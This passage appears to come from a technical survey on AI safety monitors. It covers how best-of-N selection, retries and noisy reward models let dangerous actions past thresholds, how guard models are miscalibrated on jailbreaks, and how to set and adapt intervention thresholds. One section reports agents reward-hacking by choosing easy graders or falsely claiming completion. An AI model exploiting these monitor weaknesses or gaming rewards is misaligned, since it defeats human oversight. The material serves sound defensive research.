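Suppose the true quality of the replies follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured score averages

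$$1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.50.$$

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each makes up half of the winner's score on average. The winner's true quality is only 1.25. The other 1.25 is error, although the errors of all 16 replies average zero. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula. If true quality accounts for a share $\lambda$ of the variance in scores, and the errors have variance $V$, the score overstates the winner's quality by

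$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\; m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the average highest value of N standard normal draws. With $V = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $m_{16} = 1.77$, this is again 1.25. Economists call the effect the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the item most.

Selection is still worthwhile in this example, since a random reply has an average quality of 0. How much it helps depends on the kind of error:

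| Error in the reward model | Measured, best of 16 | True, best of 16 | True, best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each reply | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Half of the variance shared by all replies | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| Identical for all replies | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.83 |
| Zero, except +10 for one reply in 100 | 3.00 | 1.51 | 0.83 |

An error that all the candidates share doesn't change which one is selected, but it can move them all across a monitor's fixed threshold at once.

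The last row behaves differently from the others. Among 16 replies there is usually no reply with the large error, and the best one wins. Among 256 there is a 92% chance of at least one, and it wins whatever its quality, so drawing more replies makes the result worse. (With thousands of replies the quality would recover, because many would have the same +10 and the best of those would win.)

### Passing a threshold is also selection

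A monitor's threshold selects for underestimates even when there is only one candidate action. Suppose an action has a true danger of 0.25, the threshold is 0.20, and the estimate errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The action passes only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too low, which happens 16% of the time. When it passes, its estimate averages about 0.17, which is 1.53 standard deviations too low. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same figure of 1.53 for harmful changes to an AI system that pass a noisy test. A designer who looked only at the log of allowed actions would see estimates comfortably below the threshold, even though the true danger is 0.25.

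Retries make this worse. If the backup policy is to have the agent try again, and the monitor's estimate has a fresh error on each reworded attempt, this action has an 82% chance of getting through within ten attempts.

A stricter threshold seems the obvious remedy, but it doesn't always work. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score that is the sum of true quality $V$ and an independent error $X$. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. If $X$ is heavy-tailed and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, then under mild conditions

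$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[V \mid X + V \ge t\big] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, the outputs that clear an extremely strict threshold are no better on average than random ones, because nearly all of them cleared it due to errors in their estimates. If the errors are light-tailed, as normal errors are, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the outputs that clear the threshold keeps rising as it gets stricter.

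Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also think that real errors probably depend on quality, whereas the theorem assumes they don't. A danger estimate between 0 and 1 can't strictly have heavy-tailed errors, but the last row of the table shows that rare, bounded errors can do the same damage at realistic numbers of candidates.

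### When low training error permits high regret

Best-of-N applies limited pressure to a score, while reinforcement learning can train a policy to maximise it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a reward model with a low average error on its training data can still produce a bad policy. They measure how bad a policy is by its *regret*, the shortfall in true reward, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

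They call a training distribution $D$ safe, for an error limit $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on $D$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$. The distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the actions it takes together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the training data.

The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere except on the bad policy's actions, to which it gives the highest reward. Since those actions are rare in the data, the average error stays below $\varepsilon$, but the bad policy is optimal under this reward model. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose harmful answers have a cat emoji in place of every space. If such answers were 0.5% of the training data, a reward model could rate all of them as excellent with an average error of at most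 0.5%.

Good coverage excludes this, but only together with a very small error. If every state–action pair has some probability in the data, $D$ is safe when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range } J}{\text{range } R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L.$$

$R$ is the true reward for one step, $J$ is a policy's discounted total, and each range is the gap between the highest and lowest possible values. The product of the factors before the minimum is at most $1/\sqrt{2}$. For a regret limit of 0.1 and a rarest pair that makes up one millionth of the data, the average error therefore has to be below about 0.00000007. The bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a better proof can't relax it much.

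In some settings no training distribution is safe. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 100 bad policies with no actions in common, such as 100 styles of harmful answer, would be enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less. Fluri and colleagues also derive exact conditions for safety, a set of linear inequalities on $D$, but computing them requires the true reward function.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one, but this doesn't remove the problem in general. The paper proves a version of the negative result for reinforcement learning from human feedback with such a penalty, if for every prompt the original model assigns a low enough probability to some bad reply.

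These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model fits the data, but not how often training would find it. They also apply only if the policy fully maximises the reward model. A system that picks the best of 16 ordinary replies will hardly ever encounter one that the language model writes once in a million attempts, so the strength of selection matters as well as the accuracy of the score.

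### How many candidates are too many

The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels would have been too expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. As they selected harder for a learned model's score, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell. They called the decline *overoptimization*. Their fitted curves predicted it well, but they found no clean law for how it depends on the amount of preference data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

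Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

$\varepsilon^2$ is now the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary replies. $C$ measures coverage and is large if the comparison policy often gives replies that the language model rarely writes. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good reply. The second term grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to include rare replies, where the reward model's errors barely affect $\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and constants ignored, the second term is 0.1 for 100 candidates and 1 for 10,000. Huang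 and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall grows at about this rate.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, picks at random among the replies that score above a cutoff, with each reply's chance proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. This limits how much more likely any reply can become than it was under the original model, so drawing more candidates no longer selects more strongly for high scores.

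Huang and colleagues tested both methods with about 8,000 candidates per question, four reward models and three sets of exam-style questions. The pessimistic method's main benefit is protection when the reward model is poor. On school maths problems, with the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The pessimistic method did better in 8 of the 12 combinations of reward model and question set, but many differences were within the margin of error and the researchers had picked its best setting each time.

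*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies pessimism to each reply separately. Its method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. When the network predicts a reply's features poorly, the reply is probably unfamiliar, so the method lowers the reply's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates and, in brackets, the highest percentage at any number of candidates.

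| Questions | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the dataset used to train the small network. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical reply worked best. A penalty for unfamiliarity can therefore limit the damage from a poor score without making the score useful.

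A designer can also look for the best N directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under common conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. They locate it with a set of random replies whose true quality is known. If $r(u)$ is the average quality of replies at percentile $u$ of the score, best-of-N has an expected quality of

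$$\int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

Replacing quality with harm gives a forecast of the harm rate for any N, without running the selection. But the forecast needs many labels, because at N = 75, half of the weight falls on the top 0.9% of scores, about nine replies out of 1,000.

### Reward models as safety filters

Designers can also train reward models to judge safety, as *Saffron-1* (2025) does to guide a language model during generation. The effect of selection depends on whether the system only checks the score against a threshold or also ranks outputs by it.

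When a yes/no filter screens candidate replies and one that passes is chosen at random, drawing more candidates doesn't change the share of passing replies that are harmful. If 10% of replies are harmful, and the filter passes 10% of those and rejects 10% of the good ones, about 1.2% of the replies that pass are harmful, however many are drawn. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) calls this a precision ceiling. Extra candidates can make up for false alarms by supplying other good replies, but they can't reduce the share of misses among the replies that pass.

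Many systems instead filter replies for safety and then return the one that looks most helpful. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how choosing the most helpful-looking reply can amplify the filter's errors. Suppose 1% of the replies that a model writes are unsafe, pass the filter and look more helpful than every safe reply. The system then returns an unsafe reply 63% of the time when the model writes 100 replies and 99% of the time when it writes 500, even though the filter's average error is tiny.

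They tested this on 714 harmful or adversarial prompts, with 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the replies, and the Beaver reward model ranked those that passed. A separate classifier's labels determined which replies counted as unsafe, so the figures include its mistakes. They then repeated the ranking on the same replies with another reward model, Skywork.

| Ranking by | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | No safe reply had passed | An unsafe reply outscored the safe ones |
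|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns split the rate at N = 256 by cause. Among the replies that passed the filter, Beaver tended to prefer unsafe ones and Skywork safe ones, so the same filter became less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. No one could have predicted either result by testing the filter alone. Wachi and colleagues also tried a pessimistic rule like Huang and colleagues'. It kept the rate with Beaver closer to that of a random choice. But with Skywork the rate was 8.7%, worse than plain best-of-N, because the rule limits helpful selection as well as harmful selection.

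*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in simulated robot arms. The monitor used a physics simulator to predict the outcome of each candidate movement, with random errors of about 10 cm added to the predicted positions of objects. It discarded movements it predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress on the task. On the same saved decisions, it made 95 unsafe choices with 5 candidates and 161 with 75.

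Part of that rise may come from decisions where the monitor would have stopped the robot if fewer candidates had been drawn. It rejected all 5 candidates at 268 decisions, which the count leaves out, but when 75 were drawn, at least one always passed. For a robot that can safely wait, this part of the rise is still a drawback of drawing more candidates.

Khattar and colleagues ranked candidate movements by a combined score for safety and progress. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 lowered the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. A perfect monitor would have lowered it to 4.5%, so the monitor's errors cancelled about four-fifths of the possible gain. Choosing randomly, with higher-scoring movements more likely to be picked, reduced violations further, for example from 9.5% to 7.2% when the simulated arm responded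 too strongly, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

Sampling more replies can also improve the average quality of the results while the system wrongly accepts more bad replies, as happened in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025). Splitting a budget of 32 replies into two batches of 16 cut these misses from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

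Training an agent against its monitor can lower the danger score without lowering the harm. Ball and Haupt (2025) warn in *Don't Walk the Line* that such training often moves outputs towards the threshold, where misses and false alarms are more common.

### Comparing selected actions with random ones

A designer can measure the effect of selection by running the whole system with the monitor, ranking and retries set as they will be in use.

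1. Collect several hundred situations and save every candidate action, with its scores. Use the number of candidates planned for deployment, and count each retry as another candidate.
2. Record which action the system carries out in each situation. Every dangerous action among these is a miss.
3. From the same saved candidates, pick one at random among those that pass the monitor. This is the control that Wachi and colleagues used.
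4. Find out which of the actions in both groups are dangerous, by running them in a sandbox or asking people who can't see the scores.
5. Compare the share of dangerous actions in the two groups, and report separately how often nothing passed.
6. Repeat the comparison with fewer candidates and with more.

Using a second AI judge for step 4 is risky, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a safety judge called Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30. If the two judges' errors were independent, it would have missed about 3.

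If the random group already contains too many dangerous actions, the monitor needs improvement. If only the selected group does, the designer can draw fewer candidates, weaken the preference for high-scoring ones or replace the score that ranks them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one with Beaver (9.1% against 13.4%), the designer needs about 850 labelled actions per group if the groups are independent, and usually fewer if both come from the same situations. The result holds only for the combination tested. Swapping Beaver for Skywork reversed the effect with no change to the filter, so the designer needs to repeat the comparison when the ranking model changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

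## Setting the intervention threshold when scores are miscalibrated

The thresholds in the earlier examples, such as 0.20, were arbitrary. A designer can instead calculate a threshold from the harm that misses and false alarms cause. The formula treats the monitor's score as the probability of danger, but most monitors' scores are poor estimates of that probability.

### A threshold from two costs

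Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $M$ the cost of a miss and $p$ the probability that an action is dangerous. Assume that stepping in always prevents the harm. Stepping in then costs $F$ if the action was harmless and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is $(1-p)F$. Letting the action through has an expected cost of $pM$. The monitor should step in when $pM > (1-p)F$, which is the same as

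$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 0.01. This ratio would hold for a coding agent if a false alarm wasted two minutes of the user's time and a miss took a little over three hours to repair. A threshold of 0.5, a common default for guard models, is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

The costs don't have to be exact. Doubling $M$ from $99F$ to $198F$ lowers the threshold from 0.01 to 0.005, which changes the decision only for actions with a danger between those values. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) studied the similar choice of when to pay for a call to a language model. Random variation of about 30% in the price of a call raised the total cost by less than 5%. But the price varied from step to step, so a designer who consistently underestimates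 the cost of a miss could lose more.

For catastrophic harms, the threshold may be too low to test. If $M = 9{,}999F$, the threshold is 0.0001, and confirming that a group of actions has a harm rate below that takes about 30,000 harmless outcomes in a row. The formula also needs to change if interventions sometimes fail. The designer then has to estimate the intervention value, which can't be obtained by recalibrating a danger score.

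### How overconfidence moves the threshold

An overconfident monitor gives scores too close to 0 or 1. As a simple model, suppose it squares the odds of danger. An action with a 0.01 probability of danger has odds of 1 to 99, so the monitor gives it odds of 1 to 9,801, a score of about 0.0001. The table shows which actions are exactly at the threshold.

| Threshold on the score | True danger at that score | Consequence |
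|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | More misses |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | More false alarms |

With a threshold of 0.01, the monitor allows actions with a danger of up to 0.09, as if a miss cost only 10 times as much as a false alarm. An action with a danger of 0.05 scores 0.003, so the monitor allows it, even though allowing it has an expected cost of $4.95F$ and blocking it only $0.95F$, where $F$ is the cost of a false alarm.

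A monitor that is overconfident about danger intervenes on too many harmless actions. For example, with a threshold of 0.90, a quarter of its interventions are on harmless actions, when the designer meant to tolerate one in ten. Most safety monitors need thresholds well below 0.5, so overconfidence that actions are safe is usually the more harmful error.

### Measuring calibration

A *reliability curve* shows the true danger at each score. To draw the curve, the designer sorts labelled actions into bins by score, then plots the share of actions in each bin that proved dangerous against the bin's average score. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. The height of the curve at the threshold is the actual level of danger at which the monitor intervenes.

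*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share dangerous in bin } b - \text{average score in bin } b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ actions fall in bin $b$. Because of the absolute value, ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. Studies of guard models often use a variant that compares the guard's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. In that variant, a "safe" verdict with a danger score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence.

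The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score also rewards *resolution*, the ability to separate groups with different rates of danger. ECE doesn't, so a monitor that gave every action the overall rate of danger would have an ECE of zero but be useless. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested scores meant to predict whether a model's output is correct. Three methods tied for the lowest ECE, 0.07, but one of them had less than half the resolution of a method with a higher ECE.

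### A low average error that hides 60 misses

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 actions. It gives 9,900 of them a score of 0.001, which is correct, so about 10 are dangerous. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.10, although 60 of them are dangerous. The first group contributes nothing to the calibration error, so

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{9{,}900}{10{,}000}\times 0 + \frac{100}{10{,}000}\times|0.60-0.10| = 0.005.$$

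With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor misses all 60 dangerous actions in the small group and the about 10 in the large one, even though its error is only half a percentage point.

The Brier score is a stronger warning. The monitor's is 0.0059, and giving every action the overall rate of danger would result in 0.0069, so by this measure the monitor is only slightly better than no monitor. Raising the 100 scores to 0.60 would lower the Brier score to 0.0034.

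A reliability curve can hide the problem too. With ten equal-width bins, and a score of exactly 0.10 counted in the lowest, all 10,000 actions fall into the same bin. The curve is then a single point very close to the diagonal, with an average score of 0.002 and a danger rate of 0.007.

With the cost-based threshold of 0.01, the monitor correctly blocks all 100 actions even though their scores are inaccurate. The error changes decisions only for thresholds between 0.10 and 0.60, so a designer needs to know how well calibrated the scores are in that range and can tolerate large errors outside it.

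### Guard models under attack

The main early study of this problem, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks, using the version of ECE based on confidence in the verdict. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging replies (MD-Judge). Six of the nine guards tended to be overconfident.

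The guards were less well calibrated on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Their calibration errors ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% on these prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% on the replies to them. WildGuard, which had the 34.9% error, still had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 92.8%. A guard can therefore give mostly correct verdicts even when its scores are useless as probabilities.

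Calibration error also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 replies. Chance alone can add several points to ECE in samples that small, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 39 points.

Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections that need no retraining. One of these, *temperature scaling*, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant $T$, chosen to fit labelled examples. Setting $T = 2$ would exactly undo the squaring of the odds in the example above. They fitted $T$ on one benchmark and applied it to the others. This reduced the average error on replies for eight of the nine guards, though by only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. It raised MD-Judge's error from 11.4% to 14.5%, probably because that guard wasn't overconfident to begin with. In a separate test,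 fitting $T$ on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better than fitting it on another benchmark.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores. If a designer sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled data, rescaling the scores moves the threshold with them, and the monitor blocks the same actions as before. Temperature scaling is useful when the threshold comes from the cost formula.

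*Contextual calibration* needs no labelled data. It runs the guard on a blank input, then divides the guard's probabilities for each real input by its probabilities for the blank one. On prompts, this lowered the average error for five of the six guards tested, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

WildGuard's results suggest why. It gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 for every prompt. This cut the error to 0.2% or less on two benchmarks that contain only unsafe prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where 69% of prompts are safe. In ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are much rarer, the correction would mostly produce false alarms. The third method, *batch calibration*, estimates the guard's bias from a batch of unlabelled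 test examples. It raised the average error on prompts for every guard.

Newer guards are still miscalibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards on seven benchmarks and found average calibration errors from 8.75%, for their own guard, to 25.8%. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best on average at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its calibration error ranged from 3.2% on one benchmark to 26.9% on another.

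### Scores with no middle

Some monitors give a designer few usable thresholds. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared safety classifiers that write out their reasoning before a verdict with classifiers that answer at once. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, a fine-tuned classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

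Reasoning pushed nearly all the scores towards 0 or 1, including those for wrong verdicts. In one example, it raised the classifier's danger score for a harmless prompt from 9% to 99%. When wrong verdicts score as high as right ones, raising the threshold removes both. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of each.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same pattern in a guard for text and images, with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. The paper's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. It still interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers when it rechecked each answer after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5, because false alarms can add up over repeated checks even when single verdicts are well calibrated.

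### ProbGuard and early stopping

*ProbGuard* predicts from the opening of a chatbot's reply whether the finished reply will be unsafe. It learns from 16 completions of each opening, which a separate judge model labels. It uses the chatbot's probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so it also has information about likely words that the chatbot didn't choose.

On three chatbots and three sets of prompts, ProbGuard's average Brier score was 79.6% lower than that of the best of 13 alternatives, and its average ECE was 71.9% lower. It had the best Brier score in all nine combinations and the best ECE in eight. On one set of prompts to Qwen3-8B, its ECE was 0.025, against 0.098 for the next best method. After only ten tokens of each reply, it kept the success rate of six kinds of jailbreak at or below 1%. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time on one set of harmful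 requests and 38% on the other.

These calibration figures are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. They measure how far each estimate is from the share of 16 completions that the judge labelled unsafe, and most of the alternatives had not learned to predict that share. The evaluation used thresholds that maximise F1 and gives no false-alarm rate on harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how much achieving the low attack success rate would disrupt ordinary users.

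The judge's errors limit how low the threshold can go. On one test set, the judge called 5.8% of safe replies unsafe. If that rate held for all kinds of safe replies, an opening that never leads to harm would still get a training target of about 0.058. A guard that learned these targets perfectly would score almost everything above a threshold of 0.01. Measuring ECE wouldn't expose this problem, because the same judge produced the targets for training and testing.

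### The same signal in different agents

A threshold calibrated on pooled data can be wrong for every agent in the pool. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) monitored agents built on the language model Qwen in a text game about household tasks. The game offered ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. A probe read the agents' activations for signs of *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing the intended task. The agents differed in how much of their fine-tuning data showed reward hacking.

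| Share of reward-hacking data | Average probe score | Steps that exploited a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Half | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The agent with the highest average score cheated far less often than the one with a slightly lower score. Across both agents' steps, the cheating rate was about 10%. If a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.20, and a monitor that assigned every step this pooled rate would never intervene. That would be right for the agent that cheated less but badly wrong for the other.

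Adding context to the probe's score sometimes helped. Wilhelm and Kao combined the score with the agent's uncertainty about its next word and with facts such as the previous action and the number of steps taken. They used a standard measure of precision to test how much better than random each combination ranked the next actions. For bad actions in general, including invalid ones, the improvement over random rose from 0.020 with the probe alone to 0.164 with all the context added. For explicit cheating, it barely changed, from 0.109 to 0.111. The study didn't measure calibration, and the agents in the table differ in their training as well as their scores. The results are still good evidence that a designer should check a threshold before using it on a different agent.

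### Choosing from measured outcomes

When the scores can't be trusted as probabilities, a designer can run the system at several thresholds and weight the results by how bad each outcome is. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results that can be used this way in an unrelated paper also called *ProbGuard*. Their monitor predicts whether a simulated household agent will break a safety rule, and halts the agent if the risk is too high. The paper's thresholds are probabilities of staying safe, so the table converts them to probabilities of danger.

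| Danger threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 prevents about 16 unsafe outcomes per 100 runs but loses about 21 completed tasks, so it is worthwhile if an unsafe outcome is at least 1.3 times as bad as a lost task. Lowering it further to 0.1 prevents another 2.6 unsafe outcomes but loses another 9.9 tasks, so this is worthwhile only if an unsafe outcome is at least 3.8 times as bad.

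The backup policy affects the choice of threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and a backup that told the agent to reconsider instead of halting it, 14.1% of outcomes were unsafe and 47.7% of tasks were completed. Both figures are better than those for halting at 0.5, so it makes sense to choose the backup policy before fine-tuning the threshold.

In the paper's driving tests, lowering the danger threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raised the false-alarm rate on safe runs from 0% to 75%, and lowering it to 0.3 raised the rate to 100%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to errors in their models, each learned from only 30 runs. A designer who tested only 0.7 would not have known that lowering the threshold to 0.5 would make the monitor stop most safe runs.

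### Order of work

1. **Calibrate within each context.** Separate the labelled actions by whatever could change the danger behind a given score, such as the agent's model, its tools or the customer. Fit any correction on one part of each group and test it on another. The mix of harmful and harmless actions should match real use, because most benchmarks contain far more harm.
2. **Inspect the region around the threshold.** Use a provisional value from the cost formula and plot the reliability curve with narrow bins on both sides of it. To measure a danger rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, the designer needs about 1,500 labelled actions with scores in that region. If there are too few, counting outcomes at several thresholds is safer than relying on the formula.
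3. **Choose the threshold from stated costs.** Write down $F$ and $M$, and count misses and false alarms at the resulting threshold. Then repeat the count with $M$ halved and doubled. If the results change sharply, the people who will bear the costs should help to settle the figures.
4. **Recheck after any change of agent or data.** A new model, tool or group of users can change what a score of 0.01 means even if the monitor stays the same. Automatic adjustment can correct some drift between checks, but only for errors that somebody notices.

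## Adjusting the threshold from errors seen in use

A threshold chosen before deployment depends on labelled data that may stop resembling the cases the monitor later handles. *Conformal* methods set a safety margin from the errors the monitor has made, either on held-out examples or in use. They work with any critic, however inaccurate, and need no theory of why it is wrong. They limit how often a certain kind of error happens, and how useful that limit is depends on the kind of error.

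### A margin from held-out errors

Suppose a designer takes 19 situations that the critic never saw in training and measures how far it underestimated the danger in each. If a 20th situation comes from the same source, its underestimate is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. Adding the largest of the 19 measured underestimates to each new estimate therefore gives a figure that falls below the true danger at most 5% of the time. This is *split conformal prediction*, the basic version of the method that Seo and colleagues used to set their uncertainty limit. With $n$ measured underestimates and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the margin to add is the underestimate with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.

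The argument holds however good or bad the critic is, but a poor critic gets a large margin, so the monitor steps in more often. The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new situation could just as well have been one of the held-out ones. The 95% is an average over possible held-out sets. With 100 held-out errors, the true coverage of any particular margin usually lies between 91% and 98%.

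Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply this to a simulated car that has to overtake another while a third approaches. The critic estimates how close the car will come to a collision or the edge of the road if a learned backup policy takes over. With the sign reversed so that high means dangerous, a value of 0 or more means failure. In the first stage of the method, the researchers sampled 10,000 states, one per run, let the backup drive on from each, and recorded how far the critic had underestimated the danger. The monitor then steps in if

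$$\hat{D}(s') + \hat{q} \ge 0,$$

where $\hat{D}(s')$ is the estimated danger of the state that the car's own action would lead to and $\hat{q}$ is the margin.

Adding the margin undermines the calibration. The researchers collected the 10,000 states with a monitor that had no margin. With the margin, the monitor steps in earlier and the car visits different states, so the calibration states are no longer exchangeable with the ones the car encounters, as Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge. The backup also takes over in states further from danger than it did in training, and it may behave unpredictably in those states. Recalibrating at the new threshold would produce a new margin, which would change the threshold again.

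The table shows their results for five separately trained critics, each with its own backup, at $\alpha = 0.06$.

| Monitor | Margin | Failed runs out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| All five together | One per critic | 2 |

The critic with the largest margin did worst. Tabbara and colleagues think its caution put the backup in control too often, in states the backup had not learned to handle. But a bad critic would also need a large margin and might come with a bad backup, so the table doesn't establish the cause. Lowering $\alpha$, which makes the monitor more cautious, did not steadily reduce failures.

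The ensemble steps in only if all five critics, each with its margin, rate the action as unsafe. This protected the car from the worst critic, but the 94% coverage doesn't carry over to the ensemble. The rule again selects for underestimates, because one critic that mistakenly rates an action as safe is enough to let it through. The chance that at least one of the five critics has an error larger than its margin could be as high as 30%.

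The second stage avoids the problem of the changed threshold by freezing the whole system. The designer then runs it from new starting positions and counts the failures. If 2 of 50 runs fail, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 12%. This result applies only to starting positions like those tested, and it no longer holds if anyone changes the threshold.

### A margin that changes at every step

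*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does not assume exchangeability. It widens the margin after an error and narrows it after a step without one. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, write a simple version as

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $q_t$ is the margin at step $t$, $e_t$ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size.

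*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents a monitor based on this idea. The monitor, called Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), does the following at each step:

1. It re-estimates the danger of the last action, using the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle and the critic's estimate for the new state.
2. It records how far the original estimate fell short of this second one. If the shortfall exceeds the current margin, the step counts as an error.
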